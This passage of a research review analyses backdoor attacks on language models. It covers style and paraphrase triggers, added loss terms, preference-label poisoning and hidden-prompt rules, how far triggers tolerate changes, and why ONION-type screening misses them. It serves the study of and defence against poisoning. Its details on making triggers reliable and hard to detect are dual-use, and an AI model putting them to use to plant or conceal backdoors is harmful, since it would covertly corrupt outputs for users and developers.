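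This payload is harder to teach because it makes up a small part of the response. If a proper answer has 200 tokens and the payload adds 12, the payload gets just under 6% of the weight in a poisoned example (12/212), because ordinary fine-tuning weights every token equally. The rest goes to the proper answer, which the model should give with or without the trigger.

Even 6% overstates how much the model learns about the trigger. The payload is always the same, so the model can easily predict the rest of it after writing the first token. The trigger mainly has to influence whether the model stops at the end of the answer or continues with the payload. That decision is one token in 212, or less than 0.5% of the weight. In an attack like Paraesthesia, where the whole response might be 15 tokens of payload, the decision comes at the first token and has about 7% of the weight.

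Wei and colleagues therefore add two terms to the loss:

L = L_ordinary + λ₁ L_payload + λ₂ L_clean

L_payload is the average loss on the payload tokens alone, so its weight does not shrink as the answer gets longer. In the example above, an illustrative λ₁ of 1 would raise the payload's share of the weight from 6% to about 53%. L_clean penalises the model for giving the payload a high probability after an ordinary input. Together, the two terms teach the model to add the payload only when the trigger is present.

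The next table gives the ASR on 200 Alpaca instructions with 20% of the training data poisoned. In each cell, the first figure is for ordinary fine-tuning and the second is for training with the added terms.

| Trigger | Mistral 7B | LLaMA-3.1 8B | Phi-4 14B | DeepSeek-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biblical | 91.5% → 94.5% | 50.5% → 96.0% | 69.0% → 96.5% | 92.5% → 93.0% |
| Poetry | 92.0% → 96.5% | 10.5% → 73.5% | 87.5% → 97.0% | 84.5% → 92.5% |
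| Shakespeare | 81.5% → 96.5% | 11.0% → 94.0% | 74.5% → 96.0% | 76.0% → 95.0% |
| Informal | 59.0% → 85.5% | 8.0% → 90.5% | 69.0% → 73.0% | 65.0% → 82.5% |
| Legal | 58.0% → 99.5% | 2.0% → 63.0% | 64.0% → 99.0% | 70.5% → 82.5% |
| Step-by-step structure | 86.5% → 99.5% | 1.5% → 94.0% | 64.5% → 90.0% | 77.5% → 97.0% |
| Inserted rare word | 99.5% → 100% | 98.5% → 100% | 91.5% → 92.0% | 95.0% → 97.0% |

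Wei and colleagues report that the added terms raise ASR for style triggers by around 30 points on average. Most of that gain comes from LLaMA-3.1, where the average increase is 71 points, compared with 17 points across the other three models.

A weak training signal cannot fully explain the low figures for LLaMA-3.1, because the rare-word trigger had an ASR of 98.5% on the same model with the same payload under ordinary fine-tuning. A weak signal seems to be enough when the trigger is unmistakable. With a style trigger, the model also has to learn which features of the text matter, and it had only about 100 poisoned examples to learn from (20% of the 500 Alpaca instructions in the training set).

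Some of the figures with the added loss may also be high by chance. In a later test of a defence, Wei and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning ten times for each combination of model and trigger. On LLaMA-3.1, the average ASR was 68.4% for Biblical style and 49.3% for informal style, much lower than the 96.0% and 90.5% in the table. The step-by-step structure did better, averaging 92.5%. These runs probably used the added loss too, since ordinary fine-tuning had given the step-by-step trigger an ASR of only 1.5%. The added loss terms clearly help, but they don't make every style a reliable trigger on every model.

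#### Why supplying data is not enough

Someone who only contributes data cannot add these terms, or the extra loss term in *Mind the Style of Text!*, because the developer's training code defines the loss.

The figures for ordinary fine-tuning are closer to what a data contributor could achieve, though they are probably still too high, because a contributor would rarely control a fifth of the data. With that much control, a contributor could plant a Biblical trigger that worked more than 90% of the time on Mistral, but five of the six styles would mostly fail on LLaMA-3.1.

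#### Support tickets that were not in the training data

An attacker who releases a model doesn't know how a customer will use it. Wei and colleagues therefore took models they had poisoned with Alpaca data and tested them on 200 customer-support tickets, a kind of text absent from the poisoned data. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR).

| Trigger | Mistral 7B | LLaMA-3.1 8B | Phi-4 14B | DeepSeek-14B |
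|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biblical | 100% | 100% | 97.0% | 99.0% |
| Poetry | 100% | 100% | 99.0% | 93.5% |
| Shakespeare | 98.5% | 97.5% | 94.0% | 98.0% |
| Informal | 92.0% | 90.5% | 81.5% | 87.0% |
| Legal | 88.0% | 90.0% | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| Step-by-step structure | 100% | 97.5% | 86.5% | 95.0% |

Wei and colleagues do not say which loss they used to train these models. It was probably the loss with the added terms, because LLaMA-3.1 had done badly without them.

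The backdoor carried over to the new task, and some rates were higher than on Alpaca. With the poetry trigger, LLaMA-3.1's rate rose from 73.5% to 100%. Support tickets may be longer than typical instructions, which would give the model more evidence of the style. The model may also be more inclined to add the payload to tickets. This seems to partly explain the results for the legal trigger, since LLaMA-3.1 also added the payload to 73.5% of ordinary tickets. The results for the Biblical trigger are much more convincing, because false activation rates were 2.5% or less on all four models.

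### Harmful answers with no fixed wording

Pathmanathan and colleagues attack a later stage of training. After instruction tuning, developers often train a model on human preferences. The data for this stage consists of prompts with two answers each, and a label that records which answer is better. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common training method, uses this loss for a preferred answer a and a rejected answer b:

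−log σ(β[d(a) − d(b)])

Here d(y) is the logarithm of the ratio of the answer y's current probability to its probability when training began. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a positive constant. The loss falls when the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

The attacker rewords some prompts and swaps the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on their answers. Training then makes the worse answer more likely when a prompt has the trigger wording. This is dirty-label poisoning, but the attacker doesn't have to write any harmful text because the rejected answers are already in the dataset.

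The payload is much less specific than in the previous attacks. No sentence or link appears in every poisoned example. At test time, the model has to write a harmful answer that fits a prompt it has not seen.

#### Measuring success without a fixed payload

String matching can detect a link in a response but not a harmful answer, so Pathmanathan and colleagues trained a separate reward model on clean preference data. They used it to score the poisoned model's answers with and without the trigger, and counted an attack as successful if the trigger lowered the score by more than a threshold. This threshold was one standard deviation above the average score difference for an unpoisoned model.

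Under this definition, the baseline ASR is above zero even without a backdoor. If the unpoisoned model's score differences are normally distributed, about 16% of them exceed the threshold by chance, so an ASR of 29% would be only 13 percentage points above the baseline.

As a check, the researchers asked GPT-4 to rate how harmful the triggered answers were from 1 to 5, and counted scores above 2 as successes. The two measures mostly agree.

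#### Informal style and learned paraphrases

Pathmanathan and colleagues found that the simplest style trigger in these experiments, an informal rewording of the prompt, was not a reliable backdoor at poisoning rates from 1% to 5%. In the AAAI 2026 version of the study, they write that simple style triggers "fail to serve as reliable backdoors".

That conclusion is broader than the evidence, since they tested only informal style. Wei and colleagues found informal and legal style to be the two weakest triggers under ordinary fine-tuning, so a more distinctive style might have worked better here. The poisoned data also contained informal prompts whose labels had not been swapped. Those were phrased as questions on someone else's behalf, while the ones with swapped labels were phrased as the user's own questions. Informality alone therefore didn't predict the harmful answer, and the model had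 to learn to distinguish the two phrasings.

The researchers got better results by training a paraphrasing model to produce the triggers. This model learns to reword each prompt so that the meaning stays close to the original but another language model can learn to recognise the rewording. The wording is specific to each prompt, so the poisoned examples don't have to share a phrase. An early version of the method tended to add the same string to every prompt, which suggests that fixed strings are the easiest signals to learn.

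The table compares these learned paraphrases with a fixed sentence. The figures in brackets are based on GPT-4's ratings.

| Share of training data poisoned | Fixed sentence | Learned paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% (51%) | 29% (26%) |
| 3% | 58% (52%) | 46% (46%) |
| 4% | 61% (66%) | 49% (50%) |
| 5% | 63% (64%) | 57% (53%) |

At 1%, the paraphrases had a modest effect. At 3% they worked on nearly half of the test prompts, and by 5% their success rate was close to that of the fixed sentence. Pathmanathan and colleagues describe the triggers as highly effective at 3%, but "partly effective" would be fairer, because the ASR was 46% and perhaps 16% would occur anyway. A model that gives harmful answers this often is still dangerous.

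Training the informal paraphraser with the same method made its triggers effective too. This suggests that a varied style can work as a trigger in preference training if the attacker chooses its features by how well a model can learn them rather than by how distinctive they look to a person. The learned paraphraser can also produce many working variants of a trigger.

The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's weights. The paraphraser was trained with feedback from Mistral 7B and a smaller model, but its triggers also worked on Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B. In the 2026 version, Pathmanathan and colleagues report that the attack also worked with a second preference dataset, made by Anthropic. But the attacker does need a fair amount of similar text. The main experiments used about 18,800 prompts, a quarter of the victim's training set, to train the paraphraser.

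### Poisoning rates and numbers of examples

The poisoning rates in these experiments are a misleading guide to how much data the attacker has to supply, so the next table converts them to approximate numbers of examples.

| Experiment | What the attacker controls | Payload | Poisoned examples | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, emotional tone | Data | A fixed sentence that usually replaces the answer | 364 (1%) | 99.3% to 99.8% on the four main models |
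| Wei and colleagues, ordinary fine-tuning | Data and training | A sentence after the normal answer | About 100 (20%) | 1.5% to 92.5% |
| Wei and colleagues, added loss terms | Data, training and loss | A sentence after the normal answer | About 100 (20%) | 63.0% to 99.5% |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues, learned paraphrases | Prompts and preference labels | A harmful answer that fits the prompt | About 2,250 (3%) | 46% |

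The attack with the highest poisoning rate used the fewest poisoned examples. The rate and the count both matter, because more poisoned examples give a model more chances to learn the style, and it learns what normal writing looks like from the clean ones. Liu and colleagues' models were trained on more than three times as many poisoned examples as Wei and colleagues', along with about 36,000 clean ones.

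The experiments also differ in models, styles and training methods, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the payload. A direct test would keep the style and poisoned inputs fixed and vary only whether the payload replaces the answer or follows it. If the training-signal explanation is right, ASR should fall as the normal answer gets longer, and the added loss terms should make up most of the difference.

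The emotional trigger worked with 364 poisoned examples, which is within the range of 50 to 500 that Wan and colleagues considered realistic for a data contributor, but its payload was obvious. None of these experiments shows an outsider using a few hundred examples in a large training set to plant a style trigger that reliably adds a discreet sentence to a good answer.

### Rules in a hidden prompt

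Hidden system prompts, which need no poisoned training data, can also use a style or a sentence structure as the trigger.

Zhang and colleagues tested hidden rules based on words, sentence structure and topic on six language models and five classification datasets. Their sentence-structure rule used the *Hidden Killer* template and had an ASR of more than 98% on AG's News with GPT-3.5. However, the rule only required the model to look for an opening conjunction such as "when" or "if", not the whole template. A model can do that by checking the first word, so the result is little evidence about its ability to recognise a full sentence structure.

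These were also classification tasks, where following the rule means choosing a different label. Wei and colleagues tested the harder case of writing free text. Their hidden prompt described a style and gave examples, and the model had to add the website sentence to an otherwise normal reply to a support ticket.

| Trigger | Phi-4 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biblical | 31.5% | 89.5% | 90.0% |
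| Poetry | 30.5% | 69.0% | 91.5% |
| Shakespeare | 23.0% | 3.0% | 88.5% |
| Informal | 29.5% | 73.0% | 59.5% |
| Legal | 35.5% | 85.0% | 83.5% |
| Step-by-step structure | 41.0% | 94.5% | 88.0% |
| Inserted rare word | 36.5% | 43.5% | 90.0% |

Phi-4 did about as badly when the trigger was a rare word as when it was a style, although a word is much easier to spot, so its main difficulty was probably following the rule rather than recognising the trigger. A weaker model can learn a habit from training that it fails to follow as an instruction. After poisoning, Phi-4 added the payload to 97.0% of the tickets in Biblical style, compared with 31.5% when the rule was in the prompt.

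GPT-3.5's result for Shakespearean style is stranger. It almost never added the payload to a reply to a Shakespearean ticket, though it could recognise Shakespearean news items well enough to change their label. In a separate test on AG's News, hidden prompts with this trigger had an average ASR of 98.95% across seven models, including GPT-3.5, which must have scored at least 92% even if the other six all scored 100%. The difference between the two tasks is another sign that success in classification doesn't guarantee success in free text.

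Wei and colleagues conclude that hidden prompts become more dangerous as models get better at understanding text. The comparison between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 only partly supports this. GPT-4 had the higher ASR for Biblical, poetic and Shakespearean style, but GPT-3.5 had the higher ASR for informal and legal style and for the step-by-step structure. GPT-3.5 also added the payload to some ordinary tickets, including 26.5% of them when legal style was the trigger, while GPT-4 added it to none with any of the six triggers. GPT-4, the more capable model, was therefore better at recognizing when the rule applied, even with the triggers for which it followed the rule less often. Both models are now several generations old, and these experiments do not show whether a current model would follow such a rule more faithfully or refuse.

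## How much a trigger can change and still work

Most experiments so far tested backdoors with triggers made the same way as those in the training data. Text varies more outside an experiment. Someone may write a sentence in Biblical style by hand, an email system may cut off the end of a message, or a translation may replace every word. A backdoor that still works after such changes is tolerant. A backdoor over-generalises if it responds to text that nobody meant as a trigger, such as an ordinary complaint in formal English.

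A simple model shows how a backdoor's tolerance for reworded triggers is related to its risk of accidental activation. Suppose a language model has learned to compute a score T(x) for how strongly a text x shows the trigger's features, and produces the payload whenever T(x) is above a threshold τ. If ordinary texts score about 0, triggers score about 10 and τ is 5, a trigger can lose almost half its score and still work, while an ordinary text would have to gain more than 5 points to activate the backdoor by accident. If triggers score only 2 and τ is 1, small changes in wording can stop a trigger from working or make an ordinary text activate the backdoor. Lowering τ makes the backdoor more tolerant but also causes more false activations. No real model is this simple, but a distinctive trigger clearly leaves more room for error than a bland one.

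### Cutting words and replacing them

The most detailed tests use fixed phrases, rather than styles, as triggers. In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024) inserted short phrases at the end of reviews, just before the question "Is this review positive or negative?" They poisoned 5% of the positive reviews, kept the correct labels and trained the smallest FLAN-T5 model (80 million parameters). They changed the phrase only at test time.

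The table shows ASR on the short reviews in SST-2 and on three sets of longer reviews.

| Wording at test time | SST-2 | IMDB | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model trained on SST-2** | | | | |
| tell me seriously (original) | 99.23% | 72.94% | 84.97% | 77.47% |
| tell me earnestly | 97.48% | 64.39% | 69.80% | 46.12% |
| tell me sincerely | 90.68% | 54.49% | 52.40% | 34.32% |
| tell me solemnly | 16.34% | 13.52% | 7.81% | 7.02% |
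| seriously | 20.94% | 15.93% | 11.71% | 10.28% |
| **Model trained on IMDB and Yelp** | | | | |
| Give your honest opinion (original) | 100% | 100% | 99.98% | 99.99% |
| Give your sincere opinion | 99.78% | 95.74% | 96.65% | 95.78% |
| Give your truthful opinion | 99.67% | 96.42% | 93.56% | 93.35% |
| Give your candid opinion | 95.61% | 74.09% | 66.70% | 67.17% |
| Give your honest | 90.68% | 46.52% | 50.45% | 56.41% |
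| honest opinion | 87.94% | 32.98% | 38.24% | 39.00% |
| Give your opinion | 64.47% | 24.15% | 17.75% | 21.95% |

In the model trained on IMDB and Yelp, replacing "honest" with a synonym lowered ASR less than removing it. On SST-2, ASR was 95.61% to 99.78% with the synonyms and 64.47% with the word removed. On Yelp, it was 66.70% to 96.65% with the synonyms and 17.75% with the word removed. "Seriously" alone had an ASR of only 20.94% on SST-2, but this result is harder to compare with the synonym results because it comes from a different phrase and different training data, and it involves removing two words out of three rather than replacing one out of four.

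Synonyms don't always work, though. Raghuram and colleagues list "solemnly" among the replacements with high ASR, but its ASR on SST-2 was only 16.34% in their results, lower even than for "seriously" alone. An unpoisoned model had an ASR of 9.87% with the original phrase, so very little of the backdoor's effect was left. They suggest that synonyms work because the model represents them similarly. If so, "solemnly" may be too far from "seriously", since it implies ceremony more than honesty.

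#### Why a small cut can have a large effect

The linear classifier from the first part of this report helps explain these results. Suppose the ordinary words of a negative review contribute a score of −4, and the three words of a trigger phrase contribute 2 each. The full phrase raises the total to 2, which gives an 88% probability of "Positive". With one trigger word missing, the total is 0 and the probability is 50%. With two missing, the total is −2 and the probability is 12%. If all three positions are filled but one word is replaced by a synonym that keeps 80% of its contribution, the total is 1.6 and the probability is 83%.

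Some words in a trigger can contribute more than others. In a model that Raghuram and colleagues trained on SST-2 and IMDB together, "honest" alone had an ASR of 51.53% on SST-2, while "opinion" alone had 10.31%. This is consistent with the table, where removing "honest" lowered the ASR more than removing "opinion".

The classifier may also explain why shortened phrases did worse on long reviews. "Give your honest" worked on 90.68% of negative SST-2 reviews but only 46.52% of negative IMDB reviews, while the full phrase worked on all negative reviews in both datasets. A full-length review usually contains more negative words, so the trigger has to outweigh more evidence, which the full phrase evidently did more reliably than the shortened one. Two backdoors with an ASR of 100% can therefore differ greatly in how much change to the trigger they tolerate.

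"Seriously" can work as a trigger on its own. When Raghuram and colleagues used it as the whole trigger in training, with a slightly different question after the review, its ASR on SST-2 was 93.86%. It failed as a fragment because the earlier model had learned it as part of a phrase. Ordinary reviews may also have limited the fragment's effect. In the poisoned SST-2 training data, "seriously" appeared 185 times in positive reviews, about 181 of them because of the poisoning, and 11 times in negative reviews. Those few negative reviews push the model to rely on the rest of the phrase as well.

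#### Two opposite results for synonyms

Synonyms seem to have had the opposite effect in the experiments by Xu and colleagues, where replacing one word of the instruction with a synonym made a very weak trigger. The difference is that Xu and colleagues used the reworded instruction as the trigger during training, so the model had to learn to distinguish it from the ordinary instruction. Raghuram and colleagues trained the model on one phrase and replaced part of it with a synonym afterwards.

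Similar representations would explain both results. If a model represents two words almost identically, it has trouble learning to treat them differently, but a rule learned for one readily extends to the other. An attacker who wants a trigger that still works when reworded therefore benefits from synonyms at test time, but has to start with wording that differs clearly from ordinary text.

### Why a tenth of an instruction can be enough

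Xu and colleagues report that a backdoor still had a high ASR after they cut 90% of the poisoned instruction. The instructions they shortened were not readable sentences, so this does not necessarily contradict the results for "tell me seriously".

They took the plausible instruction that a language model had induced from examples and converted it to Base64, to an MD5 hash, and to a compressed version that ChatGPT wrote without regard for human readability. They poisoned models with the converted instructions, then cut 15%, 50% or 90% off the end of each instruction at test time. They report results for SST-2 and the hate speech posts, and conclude that instruction-tuned models are vulnerable even to part of a poisoned instruction.

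Xu and colleagues note that the encodings are easy to learn because they are mostly random strings, unlike anything else in the training data. An MD5 code normally has 32 characters, so a tenth of one is about three. A fragment that short carries no meaning, so the model must have responded to its form or to something else about the prompt.

Several differences between the two experiments could explain the conflicting results:

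| | Xu and colleagues | Raghuram and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger before the cut | A mostly random string | An ordinary English phrase |
| Place of the trigger | It replaces the instruction | It follows the review |
| Ordinary instruction in the triggered prompt | Absent | Present |
| Part that remains | The beginning | The last word, in the "seriously" test |
| Does clean data contain the fragment? | Hardly ever | Yes, "seriously" appears in ordinary reviews |

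The missing instruction may matter most. Every clean training example included a normal instruction, but the triggered prompts had none, even before the random string was cut. A model could learn to give the target label whenever the normal instruction is absent, and cutting 90% of the string would not affect that rule.

If the model learned this rule, it over-generalised rather than tolerated changes to the trigger. The backdoor would respond to almost any prompt without the normal instruction, including one that begins with a few unfamiliar random characters. Xu and colleagues do not describe a test with new random strings or with no instruction at all, either of which would show whether the surviving fragment mattered.

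The result therefore does not show that a tenth of a reworded English instruction would work. In Raghuram and colleagues' tests, removing one word from a four-word English phrase could lower ASR by more than 80 points on Yelp and by about 9 points on SST-2, depending on the word and the dataset. A longer instruction might still work after losing more words, particularly if it is distinctive throughout, but neither experiment tested one.

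### Moving the phrase

A trigger's position can also change. Position would make no difference if the model only added up the contributions of the words, as the linear classifier does. Raghuram and colleagues tested this by training four models on SST-2 with "tell me seriously" in different places, then moving the phrase at test time. The table shows ASR on SST-2, with ASR on IMDB in brackets.

| Position in training | Tested at the end | Tested at the start | Tested at random | Tested after the tenth word |
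|---|---|---|---|---|
| End | 99.23% (72.94%) | 67.87% (25.74%) | 35.20% (14.10%) | 42.10% (14.12%) |
| Start | 91.56% (39.66%) | 93.21% (67.08%) | 43.97% (15.19%) | 47.04% (15.58%) |
| Random | 69.85% (28.70%) | 68.53% (28.70%) | 63.82% (16.78%) | 67.21% (18.09%) |
| After the tenth word | 96.60% (60.11%) | 95.72% (61.85%) | 83.00% (32.07%) | 84.87% (40.59%) |

The phrase's position clearly mattered. The model trained with the phrase at the end lost about a third of its ASR on SST-2 when the phrase moved to the start, and almost two thirds when it moved to a random place. At the end of a review, "tell me seriously" comes directly before the question about sentiment, so it reads like part of the instruction. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that triggers are especially effective in instructions, which may partly explain why the end position worked so well.

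The backdoor worked better in every position when the model was trained with the phrase after the tenth word than when it was trained with the phrase in random positions. All four models had 181 poisoned examples each, and random placement often put the phrase in the middle of a clause, where it made no sense. The random rule may have been harder to learn from so few examples.

Raghuram and colleagues also moved each randomly placed phrase to the nearest sentence boundary, and ASR on SST-2 rose from 63.82% to 97.37%. They had expected an improvement because the phrase would no longer interrupt a sentence. Another likely reason is that many SST-2 reviews are one sentence long, so the nearest boundary was the start or end of the review and the placement was no longer very random. On IMDB, where reviews have many sentences, ASR rose only from 16.78% to 23.10%.

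The surrounding text matters too. With the phrase unchanged and still at the end, the backdoor learned from SST-2 worked on 73% to 85% of negative reviews in the other three datasets. A larger FLAN-T5 model, with 780 million parameters, had a similar ASR on SST-2, 99.56%, but only 35% to 37% on the other datasets. This comparison involves only two sizes of one model family, but it is a reason not to assume that larger models learn more general triggers.

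### Many versions of one paraphrase

Changing a word or two is a minor test of a paraphrase trigger, since the poisoned examples already differ from one another. A more relevant test is to count how many different rewordings of the same prompt activate the backdoor. Pathmanathan and colleagues did this with their learned paraphrases, which make a model give harmful answers.

Their training method encourages the paraphraser to vary its wording. Two classifiers, with 7 billion and 1.1 billion parameters in the main experiments, try to distinguish reworded prompts from originals. The paraphraser succeeds when the larger classifier can tell them apart but the smaller one cannot. Both classifiers would easily detect a repeated phrase, so the paraphraser has to produce a less obvious pattern.

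After poisoning a model, Pathmanathan and colleagues generated 100 rewordings for each of 512 test prompts by changing how the paraphraser sampled its words. On average, 40% to 60% of the rewordings activated the backdoor. With the ordinary informal paraphraser, 10% to 20% did.

The second range may not reflect a backdoor, since about 16% of attempts might count as successes by chance under their usual definition. The first range is well above 16% and close to the ASR of the learned paraphrases at poisoning rates of 3% to 5%, so new rewordings worked about as often as the paraphraser's usual ones.

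An average of 50% could arise in two ways. Half of the rewordings might work for every prompt, so an attacker could keep generating new ones until one succeeded. Or every rewording might work for the same half of the prompts and fail for the rest, perhaps because the model rarely gives harmful answers to some requests. More rewordings would not help with those prompts. Pathmanathan and colleagues conclude that working variants are easy to find, but the average alone does not show for how many prompts this is true.

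They also translated triggered prompts into each of three other languages and back, and report that the triggers still worked. The requests for short answers that He and colleagues used as triggers also mostly worked after translation. Both attacks had varied the trigger's wording during training. Neither result shows that the backdoor would respond to a person who wrote in the same manner, because the variants came from the paraphraser that had written the poisoned prompts, and a round-trip translation preserves much of the original sentence.

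A backdoor can tolerate changes to its trigger even if the trigger did not vary in training. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), which presents a scanner for backdoored models, reports that approximate versions of a trigger can activate a backdoor. A defender's search may therefore expose the payload even if it recovers only roughly the right wording.

### Support tickets that activate the backdoor by accident

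The customer-support tests by Wei and colleagues give the clearest evidence of over-generalisation. The next table shows how often their poisoned models added the website sentence when the input was ordinary text, for both Alpaca instructions and the 200 tickets. The Alpaca figures are for models trained with the added loss terms, and the ticket tests probably used such models too.

| Trigger | Mistral 7B | LLaMA-3.1 8B | Phi-4 14B | DeepSeek-14B |
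|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot paraphrase | 2.0% → 73.5% | 1.0% → 15.0% | 5.0% → 86.5% | 11.5% → 97.5% |
| Legal style | 0.5% → 11.0% | 13.0% → 73.5% | 0.5% → 13.0% | 2.5% → 16.5% |
| Step-by-step structure | 0.0% → 3.5% | 3.0% → 2.5% | 4.0% → 10.5% | 6.5% → 36.5% |
| Fixed sentence about a 3D movie | 0.0% → 0.0% | 19.5% → 36.5% | 0.5% → 2.0% | 1.0% → 17.5% |
| Biblical style | 0.5% or less → 1.0% | 1.0% → 2.5% | 0.5% → 1.5% | 0.0% → 1.5% |

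On three of the four models, the chatbot paraphrase, which GPT-3.5 wrote in no particular style, barely changed how often the payload appeared. DeepSeek-14B added the payload link to 98.5% of paraphrased tickets and 97.5% of ordinary ones, a difference of two tickets in 200. Its replies were also much less similar to the reference answers, scoring 0.160 compared with 0.308 for the unpoisoned model. The high ASR for this trigger means little because the model added the link to almost all ordinary tickets too.

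Even a low false activation rate can expose a backdoor when triggers are rare. Suppose a company receives 10,000 tickets and an attacker wrote 10 of them in the trigger style. With the Biblical trigger, LLaMA-3.1 would add the link to all 10 and to about 250 ordinary tickets. With the legal trigger, it would add the link to about 9 of the attacker's tickets and more than 7,300 ordinary ones. Employees would notice the legal backdoor almost immediately, though they might take a while to notice the Biblical one.

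#### Does business prose resemble the trigger?

A likely explanation is that many customers write formally. The legal version of an instruction in Wei and colleagues' examples begins "It is requested to specify", which could appear in a complaint to a software company. The chatbot paraphrase is fluent, standard English with different word choices. Biblical words such as "betwixt" hardly ever appear in support tickets, which would explain why the Biblical trigger had so few false activations.

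The training data supports this explanation. The models learned to distinguish triggered from ordinary text using only Alpaca instructions, and the added loss term that penalises false activations used only those instructions too. Training gave the models no examples of how to treat a long, polite account of a billing error. On the scores introduced earlier, paraphrased instructions may score only slightly higher than ordinary Alpaca instructions, in which case tickets would need only a small shift in the same direction to cross the threshold. If a language model had written some of the tickets, they would resemble the paraphrased instructions even more closely, but Wei and colleagues do not discuss this possibility.

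But resemblance can't explain all the figures. The false activation rate for legal style was 73.5% on LLaMA-3.1 and no higher than 16.5% on the other three models, although all four were tested on the same tickets. If the tickets simply sounded legal, the other models should have responded to them too. LLaMA-3.1 also had by far the lowest rate for the chatbot paraphrase, perhaps because it had barely learned that trigger. Its ASR for paraphrased Alpaca instructions was only 17.0%.

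Resemblance to the trigger cannot explain the results for the fixed sentence, "I watched this 3D movie". A support ticket is very unlikely to contain that sentence, but LLaMA-3.1 trained on it added the payload to 36.5% of ordinary tickets, and DeepSeek-14B to 17.5%. The payload, an invitation to visit a website for more information, fits naturally at the end of a reply to a customer, so these models may have learned to add it wherever it suits the answer. LLaMA-3.1 already had this problem on Alpaca, where the rate was 19.5%.

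Both causes probably contribute. The tickets' resemblance to the trigger best explains the very high false activation rates for the chatbot paraphrase, since the same models rarely activated falsely on tickets when the trigger was Biblical. The payload's suitability for customer service may explain some of the rest. A researcher could test the first explanation by rewriting the ordinary tickets in casual English and checking whether the false activation rate falls, and the second by replacing the website sentence with one that makes no sense in customer service.

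These results suggest that an attacker does better with triggers that few people use by accident, even if they look stranger to a human reader. A paraphrase in standard English was the least conspicuous trigger in these tests, but it also had the most false activations. An odd style has an advantage only where users rarely write in it. A biblical prose trigger that rarely fires by accident in a support queue would fire constantly on a website for Bible study.

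### Structures the model had not seen

A backdoor may activate on unusual patterns that the attacker never used, as well as on ordinary text like that in the tickets. A July 2026 preprint tested this in code models, with structural features as triggers. After training on one structural trigger, the models produced the payload 42% to 55% of the time when given structural triggers they had not seen.

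If this holds more widely, someone who finds one odd pattern that activates a backdoor may still not have found the pattern the attacker planted. The evidence is preliminary, because the model had only 350 million parameters and the preprint has not been peer reviewed. The triggers also shared payloads, so a model that tended to produce the payload for unusual input in general would appear to have recognised each new trigger, even if it had learned nothing specific about structure.

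Some backdoors activate on a much narrower range of inputs. In a robotics study dated November 2026, paraphrases never activated the backdoor. An attacker using such a backdoor has to reproduce the trigger closely, but ordinary users are less likely to discover the backdoor by accident.

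## Why keyword and rare-word screening misses these triggers

A developer who suspects a backdoor can look for the words that activate it, either in the training data or in the prompts sent to the finished model. *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023) likewise separates defences used before training from those used after it. Training data pairs thousands of texts with answers, so a program can count which words go with which answer. With a prompt, a program has a single text and no answer, so it can only measure how odd the text is. A company that downloads a finished model usually doesn't see its training data and can screen only prompts.

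### Three kinds of word screen

A blocklist is a list of strings, such as "cf" or "bb", that a program searches for. Searching takes almost no compute, but someone has to know or guess which strings to list. *WeDef* (2022) describes one way to find candidates: insert a word into 100 harmless texts and treat it as a trigger if the suspect model then misclassifies more than 90% of them. If the backdoor's trigger is Biblical style, this test would probably not flag a single archaic word, because no one word makes up the trigger.

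The next kind of screen counts how strongly each word in the training data is tied to one answer. Yan, Gupta and Ren (2022), in *BITE*, use this score:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here n is the number of training texts that contain the word, p̂ is the share of those texts with the target label, and p₀ is the share of all training texts with that label. A word unrelated to the label scores close to 0.

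Raghuram and colleagues poisoned film reviews with the phrase "tell me seriously". Without the attack, "seriously" would have appeared about 4 times in positive reviews and 11 times in negative ones. The attack raised the positive count to 185 and left the negative count at 11. If each appearance is in a separate review and 52% of all reviews are positive, z rose from about −2 to about 12. They report that their defence, which uses word counts, detected their backdoors and identified the trigger words, but they tested it only on inserted words and phrases.

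ONION, which Qi and colleagues published in the same year as *Hidden Killer*, screens one text at a time. It deletes each word in turn and uses the resulting drop in perplexity as that word's suspicion score (*Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models*, 2023). It then removes any word that scores above a threshold, which the defender sets using clean text. Kim and Lee still used ONION as a comparison in January 2026, measuring perplexity with GPT-2, a model from 2019.

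### ONION on two sentences

The table shows how ONION, with a threshold of 100, would treat a sentence with an inserted rare word and one with the syntactic structure used in *Hidden Killer*. All the numbers are invented.

| Sentence | Word deleted | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Suspicion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plot cf moves slowly. | plot | 400 | 450 | −50 |
| | cf | 400 | 80 | 320 |
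| | slowly | 400 | 390 | 10 |
| When the plot slows, the cast shines. | When | 90 | 120 | −30 |
| | slows | 90 | 140 | −50 |
| | the comma | 90 | 95 | −5 |
| | cast | 90 | 135 | −45 |

Deleting "cf" turns an odd sentence into a normal one, so its score is far above the threshold. In the second sentence, deleting "When" leaves two clauses with only a comma between them, and deleting "slows" leaves a clause without a verb. Deleting any word makes the sentence worse, so all the scores are negative.

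ONION tests words one at a time, but a sentence structure is an arrangement of several words. Lowering the threshold would not help much, because the words that carry the structure are among those the sentence needs most. The same applies to style. "Betwixt" would be strange in a modern sentence, but in one that is archaic throughout it fits its neighbours, and deleting it leaves a gap.

This weakness can help any trigger of several words escape detection, even a fixed one. If someone adds "I watched this 3D movie" to a support ticket, deleting "3D" still leaves an irrelevant sentence about a movie. A simple search would find that sentence, but only if the defender knew what to search for.

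### Results on prompts

Wei and colleagues measured how often ONION flagged at least one word in a prompt. The first figure in each cell comes from using Mistral to measure perplexity, and the second from using LLaMA-3.1.

| Trigger | Alpaca instructions | Support tickets |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean text) | 1.5%, 2.0% | 3.0%, 2.0% |
| Inserted rare word | 83.0%, 82.0% | 80.0%, 78.5% |
| Fixed sentence | 10.0%, 9.5% | 8.0%, 8.5% |
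| Chatbot paraphrase | 1.0%, 1.0% | 0.0%, 0.5% |
| Biblical | 0.0%, 0.0% | 0.0%, 0.0% |
| Poetry | 6.5%, 1.0% | 1.0%, 0.0% |
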